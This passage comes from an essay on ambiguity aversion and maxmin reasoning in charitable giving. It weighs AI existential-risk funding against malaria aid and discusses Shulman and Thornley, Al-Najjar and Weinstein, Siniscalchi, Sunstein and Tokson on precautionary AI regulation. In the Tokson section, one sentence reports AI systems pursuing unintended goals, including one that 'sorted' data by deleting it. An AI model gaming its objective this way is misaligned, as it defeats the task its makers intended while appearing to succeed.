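- At $7 million per life, the lowest of the Department of Transportation's values, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year lowers it to $646 billion.
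- About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package therefore passes even if only present Americans count. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the cost. If they also use the department's central value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio is over 20.

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They argue that, across a thousand imagined versions of the world, each consistent with the evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their most conservative figures for everything else, the package costs more than it is worth if the reduction is below about 0.06 points. An ambiguity-averse government that could not rule out a reduction of only 0.05 points might reject it.

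The pandemic measures in the package are less open to this doubt because their benefits, unlike those of reducing AI risk, can be estimated without forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion on one estimate, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk by a fifth would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

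AI safety and governance account for only up to $10 billion of the package, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate separately what that money would achieve. Ord's 10% risk for the century is about 1.05% for a decade. At Shulman and Thornley's conservative values, the $10 billion would need to remove only about 0.15% of that decade's risk, or 1 part in 680, to be worth spending.

A package that passes a cost-benefit test may still do less good than aid. Worldwide, a 0.1-point reduction saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, so the whole package costs up to $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the reduction is 0.5 points. The aid grant saves a life for $5,000. The American government can justify paying $7 million to save an American life, but a donor who counts everyone equally can save more than a thousand people through aid for that amount. The $10 billion for AI would have to remove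 nearly 4% of the decade's AI risk to match aid on lives alone. If Greaves and MacAskill are right that $1 billion removes 1%, and each billion does equal good, it would remove 10%, well above the share required.

### Which input decides each result

The table lists the input that moves each result most.

| Comparison | Whose welfare counts | Most influential input |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy, conservative projects | People and animals, with benefits lasting up to 100,000 years | How long the benefit lasts, which changes the value about sixtyfold |
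| Duffy, risky projects | The same | The rule, which can turn a large gain into a large loss |
| Pettigrew | Everyone for up to a billion years | The rule, then the odds and values of the two extreme futures |
| Shulman and Thornley | Americans, mostly those now alive | The reduction bought, which changes the benefit fivefold |
| Running example | The 8 billion people now alive | The baseline probability, which changes the AI grant's value a hundredfold, then the relative reduction |

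The baseline probability, which people argue about most, has much less effect in the published studies than in the running example. In Pettigrew's calculation, any value gives the same ranking. Shulman and Thornley multiply by the absolute reduction, so their baseline only affects how believable that reduction is. Cutting a decade's risk of 1.85% by 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of it. If the risk were a tenth as large, the same cut would remove more than half of it, and few people would believe that $400 billion could do that.

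Forecasting cannot settle how much value to give the future. Someone who thinks a life in the year 3000 matters as much as one today will find existential risk work far better than bed nets in Duffy's first column, but may find it worse than doing nothing under Pettigrew's rule. The forecasters' dispute between 0.38% and 3% matters most to a donor who counts only people now alive and already has a firm view of what a million dollars can do.

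## Whether to be ambiguity-averse on other people's behalf

Duffy scored her projects for both milder and stronger aversion to ambiguity, and left donors to choose which score to use. Economists usually treat attitudes to ambiguity as a matter of taste, though some think ambiguity aversion is irrational. Even if it does no harm in a person's own affairs, it may be a poor guide to decisions about other people's lives.

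### A plan that comes apart

The best-known case against ambiguity aversion concerns decisions made in stages. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd. Their examples use a single urn with balls of three colours.

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays $90. The agent can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". After choosing, she learns that the ball is not yellow and may change her bet.

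| Bet | Chance of winning at first | Lowest expected payoff at first | Chance of winning once yellow is out | Lowest expected payoff once yellow is out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $60 | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $30 | 1/3 to 1 | $30 |

The last two columns come from updating each prior separately. If the urn contains no black balls, a ball that isn't yellow must be red. If it contains 60, a ball that isn't yellow has a 1/3 chance of being red. A maxmin agent therefore starts with "black or yellow" and switches to "red or yellow" when she learns that the ball isn't yellow. Yet both bets pay $90 on yellow, so she has ruled out only the case in which her choice made no difference. The switch violates Savage's postulates, under which changing a result that two options share in some state should not change which option is preferred.

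Al-Najjar and Weinstein's earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), shows how such an agent can lose money. Suppose she holds the bet on "red or yellow" and can pay $1 to exchange it for "black or yellow". She pays, since a sure expectation of $59 is better than a worst case of $30. If she then hears that the ball is not yellow, she switches back for free. She ends up a dollar worse off than if she had done nothing, whatever the colour of the ball.

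An agent who foresees this would pay almost $30 not to hear the news, because hearing it will leave her with a bet that could be worth as little as $30 instead of one worth $60 under every prior.

She could also resolve to carry out her original plan whatever she hears, but then money she has already spent affects her later choices. Suppose she can buy a ticket that pays $90 if the ball is yellow, then hears whether it is yellow, and then bets on red or black. If the ticket costs $27, her best plan is to buy it and bet on black, which is worth $33 under every prior. If it costs $33, her best plan is to skip it and bet on red, which is worth $30. When she hears that the ball is not yellow, she faces the same two bets with the same information in both cases, but she chooses black if she has spent the $27 and red if she has spent nothing.

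Al-Najjar and Weinstein count a choice as rational if the person would stand by it after someone explained its implications. They expect people who see the implications of Ellsberg's choices to be embarrassed and give those choices up. They think people prefer known odds out of a habit that works well outside the laboratory, because someone offering a bet on unknown odds there may have rigged them.

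That habit could also serve donors well. A charity whose work nobody can measure chooses which estimates to publish, so a donor has reason to suspect they are too high. But that suspicion is a reason to lower the charity's estimate of r and then maximize expected value. It is no reason to dislike ambiguity that nobody has an interest in creating, such as disagreement between groups of forecasters.

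### Replies to the charge

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoid the reversal by restricting the set of priors. They require that the set include every combination of one of its beliefs about how likely the news is with one of its beliefs about what would follow from that news. The set of priors for the urn doesn't meet this requirement. If the urn contains no black balls, the chance of drawing a ball that isn't yellow is 1/3. If it contains 60, the chance that a ball that isn't yellow is red is also 1/3. Combining the two gives red a chance of 1/9, or 10 of the 90 balls, but the agent knows that 30 are red.

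She could add the missing combinations to her set. The chance of red would then run from 1/9 to 1, and "black or yellow" would be worth nothing in the worst case. She would choose "red or yellow" from the start and never change her mind, but she would no longer have the preference that the theory was meant to explain. Alternatively, she could use the theory only for news that causes no trouble, such as whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also cover ordinary news like "not yellow".

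In *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff use a version of the same urn. They keep the agent's plan fixed and change how she updates. After hearing "not yellow", she drops the priors that would make her switch, here those with fewer than 15 black balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that nothing she has learned counts against those priors. In the example with the extra prize, she would drop them if she had bought it and keep them if she had not.

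Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, explains why each of these replies has a drawback. Economists would like a theory that allows any attitude to ambiguity, makes later choices depend only on what can still happen, and has people carry out their plans, but no theory can do all three. Siniscalchi gives up the third. His agent takes her later choice as given and picks the best plan she will actually follow.

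On this view, an agent refuses news because hearing it would leave her unable to stick to her plan, not because she dislikes information. If she could bind herself to the plan, news would never hurt her, because she could ignore it. Siniscalchi compares her to someone who prefers a 50% chance of $10 to a certain $2. That choice doesn't show a love of risk, since the gamble also pays more on average.

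He also changes the example so that news could have some value. Suppose the agent can bet only on "red or yellow" or on black, and may wait to hear whether the ball is yellow. Without the news, her best bet is worth $30 in the worst case. If she could commit in advance, she would bet on black after "not yellow" and on "red or yellow" after "yellow". This plan wins with every black or yellow ball and is worth $60. Because she can't commit, she will choose "red or yellow" whatever she hears, so the news neither helps nor harms her.

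Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes to protect himself from his later cravings. But they think the urn agent has no such excuse, because she can change how she thinks about uncertainty. Siniscalchi answers that she has already had the chance to reconsider, and that if she still has these preferences after reflection, no principle of rationality requires them to stay the same when news arrives.

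He is right that she doesn't contradict herself, but she pays to avoid hearing the news when she could have heard it and kept her bet. Whether that matters depends partly on whose money she is spending.

### What news does to a donor

A maxmin donor who counts only the lives her own grant saves, and who starts by choosing aid, has no reason to avoid news. She will switch to the AI grant only if news raises its worst case above 200 lives, so her plan saves at least 200 lives in expectation whichever prior is right.

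The danger applies to a donor who initially prefers AI work. Suppose a research grant saves 600 lives in expectation if a method works and none if it doesn't, and every prior gives the method a 50% chance of working. The grant is worth 300 lives in expectation, so she prefers it to aid. A reviewer is about to announce whether the method works, but as far as she knows, his accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

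After either verdict, the chance that the method works could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The grant is then worth 120 lives in the worst case, so she switches to aid. She knows beforehand that if she reads the review, she will save 100 fewer lives in expectation, so she would give up almost a third of her million dollars to avoid reading it. Philosophers call this widening of the range "dilation". It could affect anyone who funds AI research and relies on evaluators whose own reliability is unknown.

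A foundation can sometimes protect itself by signing a multi-year grant agreement before the first reviews arrive. This commits the foundation to a plan, an option Siniscalchi's agent did not have. An individual who reads the reviews and then follows her preferences lacks this protection.

### Defences of caution for others

A gambler who pays $30 to avoid hearing the colour of a ball loses her own money, but the donor who reads the review loses 100 of other people's lives. It would be odd for her to justify this to them by saying that her preferences had changed, since their interests had not. A defence of ambiguity aversion in charity therefore has to give a moral reason for it, not just point out that some people are ambiguity-averse.

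The philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve think it is permissible to give something up to avoid severe uncertainty when choosing for others, for instance when a doctor considers a new treatment. They combine this caution with a concern for equality in a theory they call pluralist egalitarianism under uncertainty.

Maxmin can lead to different choices for a group depending on whether it is applied to each person's chances or to the total number of people helped. Suppose a new treatment is sure to cure exactly one of two patients. The first patient's chance of being cured is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and the second patient's chance is the remainder. The standard treatment gives each a 45% chance. If both patients use maxmin, both want the standard treatment, because the new one might give them only a 40% chance. But the new treatment cures one person under every prior, while the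 standard one cures 0.9 people on average. A doctor who applies maxmin to the number of cures therefore overrides both patients, while one who applies it to each patient's chances cures fewer people on average. Pettigrew's rule led to a similar conflict, in which Ann's and Bob's preferences about who should take a gamble differed from the choice based on the total.

Brian Jabarian objects to Rowe and Voorhoeve's theory with a two-stage version of Ellsberg's experiment. He argues that in this case the theory seems to recommend something morally and rationally wrong, whether the decision maker settles everything at once or proceeds step by step.

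A coin toss shows why a second stage causes difficulty. Suppose exactly one of two new drugs will cure a patient, each has a 40% to 60% chance of being the right one, and the standard drug has a 45% chance of working. Choosing between the new drugs with a fair coin gives the patient a 50% chance under every prior, so a doctor who uses maxmin prefers the toss to the standard drug. But once the coin lands, the drug it picked might have only a 40% chance, so she returns to the standard one. The patient's chance falls from 50% to 45%, even though the doctor knew before the toss that the coin would pick one drug or the other. She could avoid this by treating the toss as binding, but then a past coin toss would determine which drug counts as best.

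Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley defend a more general idea, that rational people may care about chances as well as outcomes. Someone might value going from no chance of a cure to an even chance more than going from an even chance to certainty. Bradley has used this idea to explain Ellsberg's choices. Suppose the value of a chance is its square root. The known urn gives a 50% chance of winning, which has a value of about 0.71. If the unknown urn is equally likely to give no chance or certainty, its expected value is 0.5. Someone with these values prefers the known urn and still maximizes expected utility, because the chances are part of what she values.

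This defence doesn't help the aid grant much. Each living person's chance of escaping an AI catastrophe is between 90% and 99.9% without any grant, and a square root is nearly straight over that range, so a tiny improvement in that chance is worth only about 5% more when the baseline is 90% than when it is 99.9%. A donor with these values behaves almost like an ambiguity-neutral one and leans slightly towards reducing AI risk where it is greatest, as in the smooth model when it covered the whole world.

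### From risk to ambiguity

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that although people may be averse to risk in their own lives, they should maximize expected welfare when choosing for others. He concludes that in simple cases a donor should give everything to one charity. He thinks the most persuasive reasons for dividing money apply to large institutions.

Considering each recipient's chances supports this conclusion. Suppose one programme is sure to save 200 people in a population of a million, and another has a 30% chance of saving 1,000. Everyone is equally likely to be saved. The first programme improves each person's chance of survival by 200 in a million and the second by 300 in a million. Each person should want the second, however cautious they are, because for them the only outcomes are living and dying. A donor who squares the 30%, as the cautious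 donor did with the clinic, values the second programme at only 90 lives and so chooses the first, which leaves everyone with a lower chance of survival.

Snowden's argument about risk does not carry over to ambiguity. If the second programme's chance of success is somewhere between 10% and 50%, it improves each person's chance by between 100 and 500 in a million. Each person's own prospects are therefore ambiguous, and an ambiguity-averse recipient could reasonably prefer the first programme. Someone who accepts Snowden's conclusion about risk would need a different argument to reject ambiguity aversion, such as the one that it can lead people to make plans they later abandon.

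Likewise, spreading the two grants' benefits over everyone does not reduce the ambiguity. If you were equally likely to be any of the 8 billion people alive, the aid grant would improve your chance of survival by 1 in 40 million, and the AI grant would improve it by between 1 in a billion and 1 in a million.

### Whose attitudes count

Buchak sets out three options for a donor deciding which attitudes to adopt, but does not choose between them. The donor could use her own attitudes, those of the people she is trying to help, or an objective standard that applies to anyone choosing for others.

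The first is the easiest to follow but the hardest to justify. In the running example, a donor who puts 98% of the weight on the worst case gives to aid, and one who puts 90% on it gives to AI safety. Both donors have the same evidence, so different people benefit only because the donors' temperaments differ.

Using the recipients' attitudes to ambiguity seems more respectful than using the donor's, but it does little to help the donor choose here. Whatever their attitudes, children who would get nets do better with aid, and people in countries without malaria do better with the AI grant. The recipients disagree because they would receive different things. Their attitudes would affect which option they prefer only if they imagined not knowing which of the 8 billion people they were.

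Even then, people's attitudes differ. Buchak expects that adopting either the giver's or the recipients' attitudes would often lead to caution, since many people are averse to risk and ambiguity. But the median participant in the British experiment with real charities was neutral about ambiguity, and the experiment did not measure the attitudes of people who need bednets.

Buchak thinks there may be a good case for an objective standard of caution in choices that affect others. But the donor would need to know how much caution it requires and what to be cautious about. Maxmin favours aid when applied to the grant's own effect, but favours the AI grant when applied to the whole world.

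Buchak's other question is whether giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. On the individual view, a donor takes other people's gifts as given, while on the collective view she asks what all donors should do together. Suppose other donors have already put ten million dollars into technical research on AI, and either research or regulation may turn out to matter. A maxmin donor who evaluates the state of the whole world and sees giving as individual puts her entire million into regulation, to balance what others have done. A donor who contributes her share of the best collective plan splits her million equally between the two. In this case, the collective view would leave the world less well protected unless the other donors also changed their plans.

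### Sunstein's conditions for planning for the worst

Governments make choices for other people, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks when regulators facing ambiguity about a new technology should follow the maximin rule, which ranks policies only by their worst outcomes.

The philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable to follow the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum the rule guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the alternatives unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for climate change and added that the feared outcome must be realistic.

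Sunstein worries that the argument becomes trivial. If avoiding an unknown chance of catastrophe costs a dollar, people should obviously pay. The hard cases arise when precaution is expensive. He suggests that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Maximin makes most sense when one policy's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the safer policy does not involve very large losses.

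Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would ban it. If society can easily bear a loss of $10 million, Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably reject maximin.

Sunstein defends the idea against economists who deny that probabilities can ever be missing. Milton Friedman held that people act as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that one could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, but that this doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He concedes that cases with no probabilities are rare. Regulators can often say that a risk lies within a range, for example between 1% and 5%, and can then check whether a rule's benefits would exceed its costs even at the low end.

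Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10% or 60%, but he also warns that eliminating the worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Deciding how strong they should be takes judgement that decision theory cannot supply.

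### Precaution in AI regulation

The law professor Matthew Tokson takes a more definite position in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), which replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for setting extinction forecasts aside. He argues that governments already act on risks they cannot quantify precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. When a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he contends, a maximin strategy justifies regulating it before anyone can measure its costs and benefits. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it two weeks later.

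Tokson relies on a survey in which he says a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The AI Impacts survey supports this for one wording of the question, but another wording gave a median of 5%.

He also thinks forecasters have more evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Forecasters can split the catastrophe into steps, find precedents for each, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. For example, AI already exceeds people at chess and many other narrow tasks. Some systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, including one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Humans have driven other species to extinction at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

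Multiplying the probabilities does not remove the ambiguity, though. Suppose the chance that someone builds AI far more capable than people is between 50% and 90%, the chance that its goals then conflict with ours is between 10% and 50%, and the chance that this leads to extinction is between 2% and 20%. The product runs from 0.1% to 9%, almost the whole range in the running example. The precedents do make it harder to dismiss the risk as fanciful, which meets Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic.

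Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, also wants American agencies to take catastrophic risks more seriously, but rejects the precautionary principle. He argues that a regulator, unlike a person offered a bet on a strange event, can't refuse to decide, and that any decision treats the risk as either large enough to act on or not. He therefore wants agencies to quantify costs and benefits and add a written justification, because the estimates can depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. He also thinks they shouldn't ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

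Phillips-Robins calls the precautionary principle indeterminate for extreme risks, and AI regulation is an example. If a regulator accepts that a restriction might increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect it would, the worst case is extinction with or without the restriction. Maximin then gives no reason to choose one policy over the other unless the regulator brings back probabilities.

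More recent arguments about AI are mostly for precautions that would be worth taking anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay recommended resilience, meaning measures that limit harm and help society recover, whatever the cause. The capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues ranked in 2026 have a similar appeal, while Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of the same year comes closer to maximin. All these proposals are more persuasive the less they cost.

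### When the cost of precaution is counted in lives

Precaution has a substantial cost for the donor in the running example, since the million dollars for the AI grant would otherwise save 200 people. The grant leaves at least 99.999% of the baseline risk in place, so the worst case is extinction whichever grant she makes. Sunstein's conditions therefore give her no reason to choose the AI grant. The maxmin donor who rated the whole world did have a reason, because she compared expected deaths under a definite worst prior, which Sunstein's regulator lacks.

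A government policy might remove a much larger share of the risk. The table shows how much aid money would be worth diverting to such a policy, if aid saves a life for $5,000 and only people now alive count.

| Share of the risk that the policy removes | Baseline p of 0.1% | Baseline p of 1% | Baseline p of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $40 million | $400 million | $4 billion |
| 1% | $400 million | $4 billion | $40 billion |
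| 10% | $4 billion | $40 billion | $400 billion |

A policy that removes 1% of the risk and costs less than $400 million saves more lives than the same money spent on aid at every baseline in the donor's range, so the government doesn't need maximin to justify it. If the policy costs $10 billion, the answer depends on the baseline. At the lowest baseline, the policy saves 80,000 lives but causes a net loss of nearly 2 million, so it fails Sunstein's condition about losses. These results depend mostly on the lower limit on p. If a government could not rule out a baseline near zero, no precaution would save more lives than aid under every prior, though the government might still think a small one sensible. These sums are also too low for very large budgets, since aid does less good per dollar as funders spend more on it.

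Most regulation does not take money from aid. AI companies and their customers pay for safety tests, and few of them would have spent the money on bednets. Delay could cause more deaths than any diverted aid money. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. A rule that delayed it by a year would then lead to 600,000 deaths. If the rule also removed 1% of the risk of extinction, it would prevent more deaths than it caused only if the baseline risk were above 0.75%. That figure is above the superforecasters' median estimate and below the AI experts'.

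Rawls's condition about gains above a guaranteed minimum fails most clearly in a poverty budget. Many of the people who would receive the money have less than any reasonable minimum, and some will die without it. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people preferred a principle for distributing income that gave the highest average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. He also warns that a society could spend everything on preventing remote catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that are nearly certain. A funder who took both points seriously would look for AI safety money among people already above the minimum before taking it from the budget for bed nets.
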